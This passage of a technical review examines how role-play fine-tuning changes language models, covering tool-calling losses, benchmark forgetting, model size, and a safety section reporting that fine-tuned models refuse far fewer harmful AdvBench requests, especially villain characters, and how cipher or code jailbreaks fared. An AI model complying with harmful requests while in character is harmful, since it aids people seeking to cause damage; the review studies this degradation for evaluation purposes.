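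### Which shifts and training methods made a difference

A smaller comparison of training methods used the base versions of Qwen3-4B and Llama-3-8B. The table shows the mutual-information score, averaged over the five user shifts and the four character shifts. Higher scores are better, so negative scores are better the closer they are to zero.

| Model and training | Familiar | Unfamiliar users | Unfamiliar characters |
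|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no training, five examples in the prompt | −0.065 | −0.283 | −0.331 |
| Qwen3-4B, SFT | −0.067 | −0.076 | −0.083 |
| Qwen3-4B, SFT and reinforcement learning | −0.050 | −0.063 | −0.056 |
| Qwen3-4B, SFT with borrowed reasoning | −0.121 | −0.135 | −0.123 |
| Llama-3-8B, no training, five examples in the prompt | −0.096 | −0.507 | −0.541 |
| Llama-3-8B, SFT | −0.052 | −0.176 | −0.059 |
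| Llama-3-8B, SFT and reinforcement learning | −0.034 | −0.177 | −0.046 |
| Llama-3-8B, SFT with borrowed reasoning | −0.107 | −0.170 | −0.086 |

Li and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar users pose the greatest risk, but after SFT this is clear only for Llama. Most of Llama's fall comes from the Chinese and Japanese tests, where it scored −0.373 and −0.206. Qwen scored −0.118 and −0.096 on the same tests. On average, Qwen did slightly worse with unfamiliar characters than with unfamiliar users. This difference between the models suggests that the user shift partly measures each model's existing ability in the language.

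The recombined dialogues were not consistently harder than the familiar ones. After SFT, both models did better when only a word or phrase of the last question had changed, scoring 0.143 and 0.132. On the merged eight-turn dialogues, Qwen scored slightly better than on the familiar test and Llama slightly worse.

Reinforcement learning gave the most consistent improvement over SFT alone, scoring higher in 18 of the 24 combinations of model and test. The improvements were small, averaging 0.016 for Qwen and 0.006 for Llama.

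The team had a much larger model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, write reasoning for each training example, and trained the small models to write similar reasoning before they replied. This usually made the scores worse. In another experiment, the small models developed their own reasoning by trial and error, and did better on average than with SFT alone. The problem therefore seems to be imitating another model's reasoning, rather than reasoning itself. But the team adapted the trial-and-error method from the one they had used to build the score, which may give it an advantage.

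### A fall is not the same as a loss

Like the win rates, R-EMID does not compare a model with its starting checkpoint. Suppose a checkpoint wins 40% of comparisons on familiar inputs and 35% on unfamiliar ones, and fine-tuning raises these figures to 70% and 50%. The gap grows from 5 points to 20, although the model is better on both kinds of input. If fine-tuning had instead lowered the figures to 32% and 31%, the gap would shrink to 1 point, although the model would be worse on both.

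The untrained models in the table are the closest available comparison to the starting checkpoints, and they don't show a loss from SFT on the unfamiliar tests. Qwen scored about the same on familiar inputs with or without SFT, but much better with it on unfamiliar users and characters, so the narrow training data helped even outside the situations it covered. However, the untrained models' prompts included five examples from the training set, all with English-language users and real people, which may have hurt their performance on the other tests.

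More importantly, the team used base models because instruction-tuned versions might already have trained on large amounts of role-play data, making it harder to tell which situations were unfamiliar to the model. This makes sense for studying generalization, but it leaves out the models most likely to get worse at something with further training. To detect such a loss, a tester would run an instruction-tuned checkpoint and its fine-tuned version on every RPGBench test and compare their results on each one.

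### Dialogues longer than those in training

A situation can also be missing because the training conversations stop too soon. Kuaishou's first model did badly in conversations of more than 10 turns. It had trained on 20 dialogues of 15 turns for each pair of character and simulated user. According to the *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report*, replacing these with four dialogues each of 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 turns, which kept the total at 300 turns per pair, reduced the problem. The report gives no scores for either version.

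The missing lengths explain only part of this result. The table shows how many example replies each pair provides at a given turn, assuming training covers every reply in a dialogue.

| Position in the conversation | Only 15-turn dialogues | Mixed lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Turns 1–5 | 20 | 20 |
| Turns 6–10 | 20 | 16 |
| Turns 11–15 | 20 | 12 |
| Turns 16–20 | 0 | 8 |
| Turns 21–25 | 0 | 4 |

The original data had no examples after turn 15, so poor performance there is unsurprising. But turns 11 to 15 were as common in that data as earlier turns, and the new mixture has fewer examples of them. If performance at turns 11 to 15 also improved, something other than the number of examples must have helped.

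The model may have learned to wind down the dialogue as it approached turn 15, because every training dialogue ended there. Small errors may also have accumulated, since in use the model continues from its own replies instead of Claude's. Scores for each turn, from both the starting checkpoint and the fine-tuned models, would help distinguish these explanations.

AdaRPSet is a milder example. Its book dialogues average 14 messages, while AdaptiveBench conversations run to 20. Training on the book dialogues barely changed Qwen's score for stability over time, which went from 8.89 to 8.87. Many of the dialogues are longer than average, so the model was trained on some conversations of the test's length.

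After mixing lengths, Kuaishou's developers still needed reinforcement learning to keep replies from growing longer in later turns, and the model still got worse at tool calling.

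## Testing general abilities and safety

Kuaishou's games depend on tool calling, so its developers noticed when role-play fine-tuning damaged it. In tool calling, or function calling, the model receives a list of functions, such as one that opens a shop or reports the weather. It then writes a request with a function's name and arguments, and a program carries it out. The model's overall score on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of this ability, fell from 24.83 to 12.53 after role-play fine-tuning, according to the *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report*. This is the clearest case of role-play training harming an unrelated ability. Several other studies found little harm, but they tested different abilities.

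### How Kuaishou made the training data

Twelve of Kuaishou's 25 characters came from the novel, and the team invented the rest. Each had one profile for male players and one for female players, which made 50 character prompts. Claude played the characters, and Qwen2.5-14B played ten kinds of user, who wrote in short fragments with slang, emojis and missing punctuation.

Before a simulated user's turn, the team could insert a temporary instruction telling the user to change the subject, ask about an earlier event or the novel's world, call for a tool, or try to make the character misbehave. The training data therefore included some tool use, which makes the later loss more surprising.

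The dataset had 10,000 dialogues if the team made 20 for every pairing of a prompt and a user. The team updated all the weights of Qwen3-8B and made two passes through the data in batches of 64, which is only about 310 updates if each dialogue was one example.

The training achieved its main aims, raising accuracy on questions about the novel's world from 1.90% to 38.10% and the score for playing its characters consistently from 85.14 to 90.92. The starting model even had some help in the role-play tests, because the team added a length limit to its prompt to stop it from writing far too much.

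### Which tool-calling skills the model lost

The loss was uneven. The model could still make a single call, but it almost never made several calls at once, and it almost always made a call when it should have made none.

| What the test requires | Before | After SFT |
|---|---|---|
| One call, with one function available | 75.83 | 71.92 |
| One call, with several functions to choose from | 95.50 | 94.50 |
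| Several calls to one function | 93.00 | 0.50 |
| Several calls, with several functions to choose from | 89.00 | 0.50 |
| No call, because no function fits | 79.69 | 8.96 |

The first four rows make up an average called "Non-Live AST". "Non-live" means that the benchmark's developers wrote the tests themselves instead of collecting them from users. AST stands for abstract syntax tree, the parsed structure of a call, which a program compares with the correct answer. The average fell from 88.33 to 41.85. Each row counts for a quarter, so the two tests with several calls account for

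$$\frac{92.5 + 88.5}{4} = 45.25$$

of the 46.48 points lost, or about 97%.

Calling a function when none fits accounts for about 58% of the drop in the overall score, and the non-live tests account for about 38%. These shares are calculated from the overall score's formula, which is one tenth of the sum of the non-live average, the average for tests collected from users, and the score for making no call when no function fits. Other parts of the leaderboard, such as tasks that take several turns, seem to have added nothing to the score before or after training, so the totals don't show whether those abilities changed.

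Accuracy on single calls also fell, from 83.72% to 72.87% on the tests collected from users with one available function. The percentages correspond to 258 tests, so the drop is about three standard errors, too large to attribute to chance.

### A possible habit of making one call

The scores suggest that the model learned to make exactly one call whenever it had a list of functions. This is an inference, because the team published the scores but not the calls.

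Suppose a player asks for the weather in Paris and Rome. The correct answer contains two calls, but a model with the habit of always making exactly one would write the call for Paris and stop, and it would get no credit for half an answer. If the player only said good morning, the model would look up the weather anyway. It would do well only on requests that need exactly one call.

If Kuaishou's model had forgotten how to call functions, its scores would probably have been different. Writing two calls takes the same knowledge of names and arguments as writing one, and the model still chose correctly among several functions 94.5% of the time. A model that had lost this knowledge would mostly write ordinary text, so it would score well on tests where the right answer was to make no call, but Kuaishou's model did very badly on those tests.

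SFT could teach this habit if every training reply that used a tool contained exactly one call, but the team does not report how many calls each reply contained. It also does not report whether the prompts listed functions in dialogues where the character never used them. If prompts listed functions only when a call followed, the model had no examples of not using a listed function.

The habit does not explain the drop in single calls on the user-collected tests. The model may also have written the calls for both Paris and Rome, but in a layout that the scoring program could not read. Reading a few dozen outputs would show whether this happened. A tester could also add the opening marker of a second call after the first and let the model continue. If the model then filled in Rome correctly, it still knew how to make the second call and had only stopped too early.

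The team later recovered nearly all of the tool-calling score by distilling role-play from the damaged model into a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B. They concluded that the damage was reversible, but the damaged model itself never recovered, so the result does not show whether it still had its tool-calling ability.

### Studies that found little loss

Four other studies, each using a different kind of role-play training, report small losses or none. Lai and colleagues taught models to side with a character in moral dilemmas. *Video2Roleplay* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) paired social media videos with dialogues in which the model answers as the person shown. *Enhancing Persona Consistency for LLMs' Role-Playing using Persona-Aware Contrastive Learning* (Ji, Lian and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to ask itself questions about its character before replying. *RoleMRC* (Lu, Li and colleagues,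 2025) combined free conversation with questions about written passages, some of which the character should decline to answer.

Three of the studies used both SFT and preference training, which takes two responses to the same prompt and makes one more likely relative to the other.

| Study | Starting checkpoint | Training data | Method | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct | single decisions with reasons | SFT or preference training | mathematics, knowledge, graduate-level science, common falsehoods |
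| Zhang and colleagues | InternVL2.5-8B, a chat model that accepts video | 700,000 dialogues about 60,000 videos, less a small test set | SFT with LoRA, one pass | eight tests of knowledge, language, reading and mathematics |
| Ji and colleagues | Qwen-7B-Chat | 1,000 replies by a GPT model, then the model's own replies | SFT, then preference training | six tests of knowledge |
| Lu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, both base models | 40,000 role-play examples and 40,000 general instructions | SFT of all weights, then preference training | nine tests, including mathematics and following instructions |

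None of these tests involves calling tools, and Kuaishou's developers published no scores for mathematics or general knowledge. So the same kind of training could produce both sets of results.

The scores of Lai and colleagues' Qwen model changed little after SFT, apart from a three-point drop on a test of common falsehoods. Their Llama model scored 75.1% in grade-school mathematics before and after SFT, and fell from 30.1% to 27.7% on graduate-level science questions. But it scored only 34% on MMLU before training, where guessing would give 25% and Lu and colleagues measured 68% for the closely related Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Something probably went wrong with the test, so the steady MMLU score after training is little reassurance.

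The dilemma training also made Qwen slightly worse at a different kind of role-play. On RoleBench questions that test how well a model follows instructions in character, its word overlap with the reference answers fell from 0.238 to 0.210. Training on one narrow kind of role-play can evidently lower a model's score on another kind while its mathematics score stays the same.

Zhang and colleagues' model did slightly worse on seven of its eight general tests. The average loss was 0.9 points, with MMLU falling from 73.67 to 73.27 and grade-school mathematics from 76.27 to 75.36. The largest drop, from 73.08 to 70.19, was on a test of what pronouns refer to, but that test has only 104 questions, so the drop is three answers. No single change is convincing, but seven declines in eight tests suggest a small general loss, which the team calls an "alignment tax".

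After training, Ji and colleagues' model scored higher on four tests and lower on two. The largest change was a drop from 33.5 to 29.5 on elementary science questions, and the average score barely moved. The Chinese medical test could hardly have shown a loss because the model scored only 24.2% before training, close to guessing.

Ji and colleagues did not run the knowledge tests on a model trained with SFT alone. They trained one for their role-play tests, where its human-likeness score fell from 3.04 to 2.74. Their results suggest that their method preserves knowledge but can't show whether ordinary role-play SFT would have damaged it.

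### Why the baseline matters in RoleMRC

Lu and colleagues conclude that every role-playing model they examined kept its general abilities, except Peach-9B-Roleplay, which came from another developer. However, they compared each model with the checkpoint it was trained from, and both of their own models were trained from base models. Base models follow instructions poorly, so almost any training on requests and responses will improve them.

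| Test | Llama base | Llama after SFT | Llama Instruct | Qwen base | Qwen after SFT | Qwen Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 16.67 | 42.09 | 57.67 | 38.25 | 42.81 | 65.71 |
| Grade-school mathematics | 48.98 | 56.18 | 77.41 | 78.70 | 78.54 | 81.20 |
| Competition mathematics | 17.78 | 12.78 | 34.10 | 36.78 | 32.70 | 40.28 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 63.27 | 59.30 | 68.10 | 71.75 | 71.19 | 71.76 |
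| **Average of all nine** | **38.09** | **42.17** | **49.91** | **50.16** | **49.83** | **53.80** |

Llama's average rose by 4.08 points after SFT, but it was still 7.74 points below Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's. More than two thirds of the gain came from the instruction-following test. Qwen's average fell by 0.33 points, a drop the team doesn't mention in its conclusion, and was 3.97 points below the instruction-tuned version's.

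These gaps show what a developer gives up by training a base model on this data instead of using the official instruction tuning. They don't measure forgetting, because Lu and colleagues' models had no official instruction tuning to lose. Measuring forgetting would have required training the Instruct versions on the same data and testing them again.

The table also shows some real losses. Both models scored lower than their base versions on competition mathematics, and Llama lost four points on MMLU. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so a four-point drop is far larger than chance would explain. These losses occurred even though half of the SFT examples were general instructions.

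Peach, the one model that Lu and colleagues single out, also started from a base model, Yi-1.5-9B. Its average fell from 45.27 to 42.81, mostly because its score in competition mathematics dropped from 29.98 to 18.40. But its score for following instructions, an ability that base models lack, rose from 33.57 to 41.49.

Humanish-Llama-3.1-8B is the only role-play model in the comparison with a full set of scores and an instruction-tuned starting checkpoint. Its average rose slightly, from 49.91 to 50.59, but its grade-school mathematics score fell from 77.41 to 71.72, a drop of more than three standard errors. The average rose because the model's score on graduate-level science questions increased from 12.72 to 21.65. Without that test, the average would have fallen by about 0.35 points. Both science scores are below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the gain probably reflects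 answers in a more readable format rather than better knowledge of science.

### Two accounts of forgetting

A model's score can drop after further training for two reasons, though researchers often call any such loss *catastrophic forgetting*. Training may change the weights that support an ability, so that the ability itself deteriorates. Or the ability may survive, but the model misidentifies the task and responds as it learned to during fine-tuning.

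A simple formula separates the two. Let *k* stand for the kind of task that the model treats a prompt *x* as. Its chance of a correct answer is

$$P(\text{correct}\mid x)=\sum_k P(k\mid x)\,P(\text{correct}\mid x,k)$$

Suppose a user asks for a summary of an article, and the starting model treats this as a general request 95% of the time and as a chat between characters 5% of the time. If it writes a good summary in 90% of the cases it treats as general requests and in none of the others, it succeeds about 86% of the time.

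After role-play training, the model might treat only 20% of prompts for a summary as general requests. If it still wrote a good summary in 90% of those cases, as before, its success rate would fall to 18%. Alternatively, it might recognize the request 95% of the time but write a good summary in only 19% of those cases, which would also give a success rate of 18%. Both changes happen in the weights, and evaluators cannot distinguish them from a single test score.

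| Test | If the ability has deteriorated | If the model misreads the task |
|---|---|---|
| A clearer prompt, or the first words of the right answer | helps little | helps a lot |
| Multiple-choice questions scored by probability | scores fall too | scores change little |
| Prompts that look nothing like the training data | scores may fall as well | scores stay about the same |
| Retraining on a few examples | slow recovery | fast recovery |

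None of these tests is decisive by itself. A model can keep a strong habit even when the prompt is clear, as mT5 did with its "True" or "False" answers. Fast retraining may also teach a skill again instead of uncovering it. To check for this, a tester could measure how quickly a similar model without the skill learns it from the same examples.

Several results fit the second account. Shi and colleagues' models did much worse on questions that required a written answer, but not on multiple-choice questions. Kuaishou's model kept the knowledge needed for a function call but used it at the wrong times. Zhang and colleagues trained their model on replies of only a sentence or two, yet it could still work through mathematics problems. The training prompts contained video frames, which may have made them easy to distinguish from written mathematics problems. Training with LoRA could also explain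 the small loss.

The MMLU drops in the RoleMRC study are harder to explain this way. Writing in the wrong style should have little effect on multiple-choice scores, but Llama still lost four points and Peach lost nearly three. The models probably lost some knowledge, or some of their ability to use it.

Studies of other kinds of fine-tuning also give mixed evidence. In *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026), three instruction-tuned models did worse in nearly every subject of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, after training on LIMO, a small set of mathematics problems with worked solutions. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's scores fell by 11.97% in engineering and 5.70% in physics, but by only 0.26% in history and 0.12% in business. If the model had only stopped giving answers in the required form, its scores should have fallen by similar amounts in every subject. But engineering questions may need longer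 calculations, so a change in how the model reasons could also explain the pattern.

*SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reported much larger losses. Scores for general abilities, including following instructions and understanding several languages, fell by an average of 33.2 points after SFT. In one test of both mathematics and answer formatting, mathematical accuracy rose from 40.6% to 65.0%, but the model no longer followed the format rules. An application that needed both would reject many of the correct answers. The scores do not show whether the model had lost the ability to follow the rules or had only stopped treating them as part of the task.

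The most likely explanation for the decline in role-play models is a combination of changed habits, which cause the most dramatic failures, and a smaller loss of knowledge or skill. A direct test would give a role-play model and its starting checkpoint the same questions in three ways: with the character's profile, with an ordinary assistant prompt, and with the first words of the answer already written. If removing the profile closed the gap between the two models, the role-play model had been misreading the task.

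### How far refusals fell

Zhao and colleagues trained each of their 95 single-character versions of LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct with one pass through that character's data, limiting responses to 128 tokens. They then gave the models 520 harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark, and GPT-4o judged which replies were refusals.

The average refusal rate fell by 23.68 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues describe this as a decline of 24.05%, which is the drop as a share of the starting rate. The starting model failed to refuse about 8 of the 520 requests, while the fine-tuned models failed to refuse about 131 on average.

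Refusal rates varied widely around this average, depending on the character. The model trained as Freddy Krueger, the murderer in *A Nightmare on Elm Street*, refused 23.5% of harmful requests, and the one trained as Gaston, the villain of *Beauty and the Beast*, refused 44.7%. The rates were 88.9% for Stephen Hawking and 94.0% for Queen Catherine. Zhao and colleagues conclude that villainous characters carry the greatest risk.

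The lack of refusals in RoleBench can't explain a range of 70 points between characters, because it applies to all of them. The characters' manner is a more plausible cause. Zhao and colleagues inspected the examples their method had marked as risky and found that Gaston's were more abrasive and exaggerated than his other lines. A model that learns to be rude and boastful may also become less likely to decline a request.

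The character's profile could also lower refusals without any fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues report that adding a profile to the starting model's prompt raised its role-play score, but they don't give its refusal rate with the profile. Testing the starting model with Freddy Krueger's profile would show how much of the drop in refusals comes from the profile alone.

### Differences between starting models and kinds of attack

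In a smaller experiment with ten characters, Zhao and colleagues compared three instruction-tuned models. They averaged refusals over three sets of plainly harmful requests. They also tried five jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request or surround it with text meant to prevent a refusal.

| Starting checkpoint | Plain requests refused before | After SFT | Jailbreaks refused before | After SFT |
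|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct | 95.06 | 72.97 | 78.80 | 46.10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 94.31 | 81.31 | 45.60 | 47.34 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 98.10 | 91.44 | 30.40 | 35.94 |

All three models refused fewer plain requests, but the drop was more than three times as large for LLaMA as for Gemma. The drop for one starting checkpoint is therefore a poor guide to how large it will be for another.

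Resistance to jailbreaks fell sharply for LLaMA but rose slightly for Qwen and Gemma. Two of the attacks hide the request in a cipher or in computer code, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned models had become worse at decoding it. If so, the higher scores for Qwen and Gemma may reflect a loss of general ability rather than greater safety. The team did not test this explanation, but could have done so by asking the same models to decode harmless messages.

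Another of their experiments suggests that the ability to refuse survived the training. They gave the fine-tuned LLaMA models ROSE, a method that changes how a model chooses its tokens without changing its weights. The refusal rate for plain requests rose from 72.97% to 94.48%, almost the rate before fine-tuning. This is what the second account of forgetting predicts, since ROSE could not have put knowledge back into the weights. But the role-play score fell from 26.62 to 23.67, losing more than half of the gain from fine-tuning. ROSE might also make a model refuse harmless requests, but these benchmarks don't include any.

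### Why Kuaishou's safety scores rose

Kuaishou's model scored higher on all three of its safety tests after SFT.

| Test | Before | After SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps to its character and rules when a user tries to break them ("Adversarial") | 42.49 | 73.51 |
| Avoids sensitive political topics | 81.95 | 97.74 |
| Refuses sexual requests | 95.20 | 97.87 |

The largest gain is on the adversarial test, which measures whether the model stays in character when a user tries to talk it out of the role or exploit a gap in the profile. It does not measure whether the model refuses harmful requests. Staying in character is partly a role-play skill, and the training data included simulated users who behaved in the same way. The other two tests measure refusals, but only for topics that a game company wants its characters to avoid.

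These results therefore don't contradict Zhao and colleagues' findings. AdvBench contains requests for help with crimes and other harm, and Kuaishou's developers did not report a test of that kind. Their model might refuse to discuss an election but still explain how to pick a lock when playing a thief.

The training examples may still explain part of the difference, since RoleBench has no refusals to imitate, but the studies also used different starting checkpoints, characters and tests. A developer could check this explanation by training two copies of the same checkpoint, one on RoleBench as published and one on RoleBench with a few hundred in-character refusals added. Both models should also be tested on harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would score perfectly on every refusal test described here.

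## Comparing model sizes and starting checkpoints

*AdaMARP* provides weak evidence that larger models lose less from role-play fine-tuning, because its 70B scores do not come from the same model before and after training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost 0.22 points after training on CoSER. A 70B CoSER model scored 8.61, which is 0.07 points below the 8.68 scored by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

### What the 70B figures compare

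Xu and colleagues tested the 70B CoSER model released by CoSER's developers rather than training it themselves. In the abstract of *CoSER*, Wang and colleagues write only that they built on "LLaMA-3.1 models", which could mean base or instruction-tuned ones. The model card, *CoSER Models*, lists the starting checkpoints as LLaMA-3.1-8B and LLaMA-3.1-70B. Meta adds "Instruct" to the names of its instruction-tuned versions, so CoSER's developers probably started from the base models.

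If so, the 70B CoSER model never had Meta's instruction tuning to lose. The gap of 0.07 would then be between two models trained from the same base, one by Meta and one on CoSER's mix of role-play and general instruction data. The 7B and 70B results also come from different model families.

The gap may also be larger than 0.07. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct averaged 8.91 for internal coherence with a standard deviation of 0.90, and 99 scores of 9 and one 0 would produce those figures. Its other eleven standard deviations are also close to 1, so one dialogue probably scored zero on everything, perhaps because of a technical failure. Without that dialogue, the model would average about 8.77 and the gap would be 0.16. The 7B starting model seems to have had a similar dialogue, and removing it would widen the 7B loss from 0.22 to about 0.29. The larger model's gap would still be smaller, but it would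 be about half the 7B gap instead of a third.

The two environment scores account for 73% of the net gap at 70B, compared with 57% at 7B. CoSER's training responses rarely describe the surroundings, and this seems to contribute to the gap at both sizes.

### Gains from AdaRPSet at three sizes

The only controlled comparison across a wide range of model sizes uses AdaRPSet, which matches the test's format. Training on it raised every model's score. The highest score of any model in the test was 9.27, and the last column shows how much of the gap to that score each model closed.

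| Starting checkpoint | Before | After AdaRPSet | Gain | Share of the distance to 9.27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8.37 | 8.72 | 0.35 | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 8.70 | 8.84 | 0.14 | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 8.71 | 8.81 | 0.10 | 18% |

Larger models gained less, but the gain may depend mainly on the starting score rather than on size. The 14B and 72B models started with almost the same score and gained almost the same amount, although the 72B model is about five times as large. The 7B model started lower and gained more.

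One possible reason is a ceiling effect, where scores are already so high that the test can hardly register improvement. The 72B model started at 8.96 for fluency, and the best model in the whole test scored only 8.99. After training on AdaRPSet, Llama-3.1-8B received exactly 9 for internal coherence in all 100 dialogues. When a judge gives nearly every model a 9, a large model could get slightly better or worse without its score changing.

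However, a ceiling effect does not explain every score. Training raised the 72B model's environmental utilization score by just 0.05, compared with 0.32 for the 7B model, even though the 72B model started at 7.66 and another model reached 8.72.

AdaRPSet may instead pull models toward the quality of its own examples. All five models trained on the full dataset scored between 7.63 and 7.84 for environmental utilization, whatever their size or family. Moving to that level improves a weak model more than a strong one that is already there. By the same reasoning, poor data could lower a stronger model's score more, because it starts higher. The CoSER models are some evidence against this, since the 70B version still scored higher for environmental utilization than the 8B version (7.19 versus 6.71) after training on the same role-play data.

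Gains don't always shrink with size, either. Among the trained scene managers, the 14B model's overall score rose by 0.74 and the 7B model's by 0.41. Speaker discipline fell by about the same amount at both sizes.

These results don't show whether larger models lose less from badly matched data, because Xu and colleagues trained only the 7B Qwen model on Beyond Dialogue, Crab and CoSER. Training the 14B model on Crab would be a good next test. Crab lowered the 7B model's score by 1.49 points, so if the 14B model's score fell by only half as much, 100 dialogues per model would be enough to detect the difference.

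### Base and instruction-tuned starting points

A base model has no instruction tuning to lose, so the same role-play data can improve it while harming its instruction-tuned version. Suppose the base model scores 4.0 before training and the instruction-tuned version scores 8.2. If both score 7.7 after training on the same data, a study of the base model could report a gain of 3.7 points, while a study of the instruction-tuned version could report a loss of 0.5.

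The AdaMARP results for Llama-3.1-8B are hard to interpret for this reason. Xu and colleagues did not report the base model's score before training or test Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so the scores after training have no baseline. Even a low score for the base model would have been useful, and a few example dialogues in its prompt might have helped it follow the required format.

The starting checkpoint may change which dataset looks harmful. Llama-3.1-8B scored about the same after training on Crab (7.68) as on the book scenes from AdaRPSet (7.70), while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 6.88 with Crab and 8.49 with the book scenes. A developer who tested only the Llama model would have had no reason to avoid Crab. One possible explanation is that Qwen could already produce the required format and lost that ability only when trained on Crab, while Llama had to learn the format during fine-tuning and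 did not learn it well from either dataset. But the two models also differ in family and pre-training, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of instruction tuning.

A direct comparison, which is missing, would train Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same data and test both before and after. *CogDual* (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on examples based on CoSER. However, it added structured reasoning to the examples and then used reinforcement learning, so its final scores could not isolate the effect of the dialogues.

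Among the Llama base models trained on AdaRPSet, the larger model did no better than the smaller one. The 70B model scored 8.70, about the same as Meta's instruction-tuned version, but the 8B model scored 8.89. The 0.19 difference is at least 1.9 standard errors, so it may not be due to chance. The training settings may have suited the smaller model better.

### Kuaishou's 4B and 8B models

The *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* gives scores for two sizes of instruction-tuned Qwen3 before and after SFT. The table shows scores from the test with general characters, rather than characters from the team's own fictional world.

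| Score | 4B before | 4B after SFT | 8B before | 8B after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping to the character | 75.25 | 80.07 | 85.30 | 86.21 |
| Remembering earlier facts | 80.50 | 73.23 | 79.50 | 82.41 |
| Avoiding repetition | 46.77 | 85.17 | 80.91 | 85.23 |
| Language quality | 86.92 | 90.02 | 98.17 | 94.70 |
| Suitable reply length | 96.74 | 68.58 | 97.80 | 81.76 |

The memory scores are the clearest sign that the smaller model lost more. Each test dialogue has one pass-or-fail check of whether the character remembers something established earlier, such as the player's nickname. The percentages are consistent with a test of about 200 dialogues. If so, the 4B model's drop of 7.27 points is about 1.7 standard errors and the 8B model's rise of 2.91 points is less than one, so the SFT results alone are not strong evidence of a difference.

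The evidence is stronger after the next stage, in which the team used reinforcement learning to correct the format, length and repetition of replies. The 4B model's memory score fell further, to 67.50, 13 points (about three standard errors) below its starting checkpoint. The 8B model scored 80.50, one point above its starting checkpoint.

However, memory improved at both sizes for characters from the paper's fictional world. After SFT, the 4B model rose from 52.50 to 56.25 and the 8B model from 60.00 to 75.00. These scores, each an average of five runs, vary a great deal. A commercial model in the same test had a standard deviation of 23.63 points between runs. The scores are consistent with a test of only 16 dialogues per run.

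Which model lost more on reply length also depends on the test. With general characters, the 4B model lost 28 points and the 8B model lost 16. With characters from the fictional world, the 4B model lost about 9 points and the 8B model about 16. Some of these drops may come from removing the extra length limit in the starting models' prompts.

The two remaining scores show how much the starting level matters. For avoiding repetition, the models began 34 points apart and finished with nearly the same score. For language quality, the 8B model started near the top and fell, while the 4B model started lower and rose. The 4B model's language was still worse after training, so its improvement doesn't mean it was more robust.

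The smaller model also learned less about the fictional world, answering 26.67% of questions correctly after SFT, compared with 38.10% for the 8B model. The team reported the largest loss, in tool calling, only for the 8B model, so it cannot be compared across sizes.

### Other comparisons of Qwen and Llama

Li and colleagues fine-tuned eleven models of several sizes, but they give detailed results only for Qwen3-4B and Llama-3-8B, which differ in family and generation as well as size. After SFT, the smaller Qwen model had a better average mutual-information score across all tests (−0.057) than the Llama model (−0.093).

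Li and colleagues also continued training both models from their SFT checkpoints, which allows a before-and-after comparison. The two methods were preference training and rejection-sampling fine-tuning. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the model wrote five responses to each prompt and was then trained on the highest-scoring one.

| Average score | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| After SFT | −0.057 | −0.093 |
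| After further preference training | −0.253 | −0.489 |
| After further rejection-sampling fine-tuning | −0.722 | −0.233 |

Preference training and rejection-sampling fine-tuning both made the 4B and 8B models worse. Preference training did twice as much harm to the 8B model as to the 4B model, while rejection-sampling fine-tuning did almost five times as much harm to the 4B model as to the 8B model. Since the training method can change which model is harmed more, one comparison between two sizes is not enough to establish a rule about size.

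### Research on forgetting and scale

Studies of other kinds of fine-tuning do not settle the question either. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (Kalajdzievski, 2024) found that forgetting increases with the number of parameters fine-tuned. The experiments varied the size of the LoRA adapter, and the largest had 32 times as many weights as the smallest. But they all used Llama 2 7B chat, so they do not show whether model size affects forgetting.

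Kalajdzievski measured forgetting by how far the fine-tuned model departs from the starting model's predictions on encyclopedia text. If ŷ<sub>*t*</sub> is the token that the starting model predicts at position *t*, and *p*<sub>new</sub> is the fine-tuned model's probability for it, the measure over *N* positions is

$$\mathcal{L}_f=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p_{\text{new}}(\hat y_t\mid x_{<t})$$

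where *x*<sub><*t*</sub> is the text before that position. The starting model itself scores above zero, because it is never completely certain of its own predictions. A higher score after fine-tuning means that the new model has moved away from them.

This measure can reveal changes that accuracy doesn't show. In one experiment, accuracy on difficult multiple-choice questions fell only from 54.1% to 52.0%, but the fine-tuned model gave the same answer as the starting model on just 67.2% of the questions. Its new correct answers nearly made up for its new mistakes. A role-play model's answers could change as much while its score on a knowledge test stays steady.

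Kalajdzievski trained adapters of different sizes on general instructions and, separately, on recent news articles. In both cases, forgetting rose in nearly a straight line as the model fitted the new data better, and results for the different sizes fell close to the same line. Smaller adapters forgot less mainly because they had learned less. This agrees with *InstructReplay*, where LoRA forgot less and learned less than full fine-tuning.

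In 2023, Luo and colleagues compared models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and, according to Kalajdzievski, found that the larger ones forgot more. In one example, accuracy on the social science part of MMLU fell from 36.18% to 26.06%. Guessing would give 25%, so this model lost nearly all of its advantage over chance. A smaller model that started at 28% could have fallen only about three points before reaching chance. Larger models may therefore seem to forget more simply because they start with higher scores.

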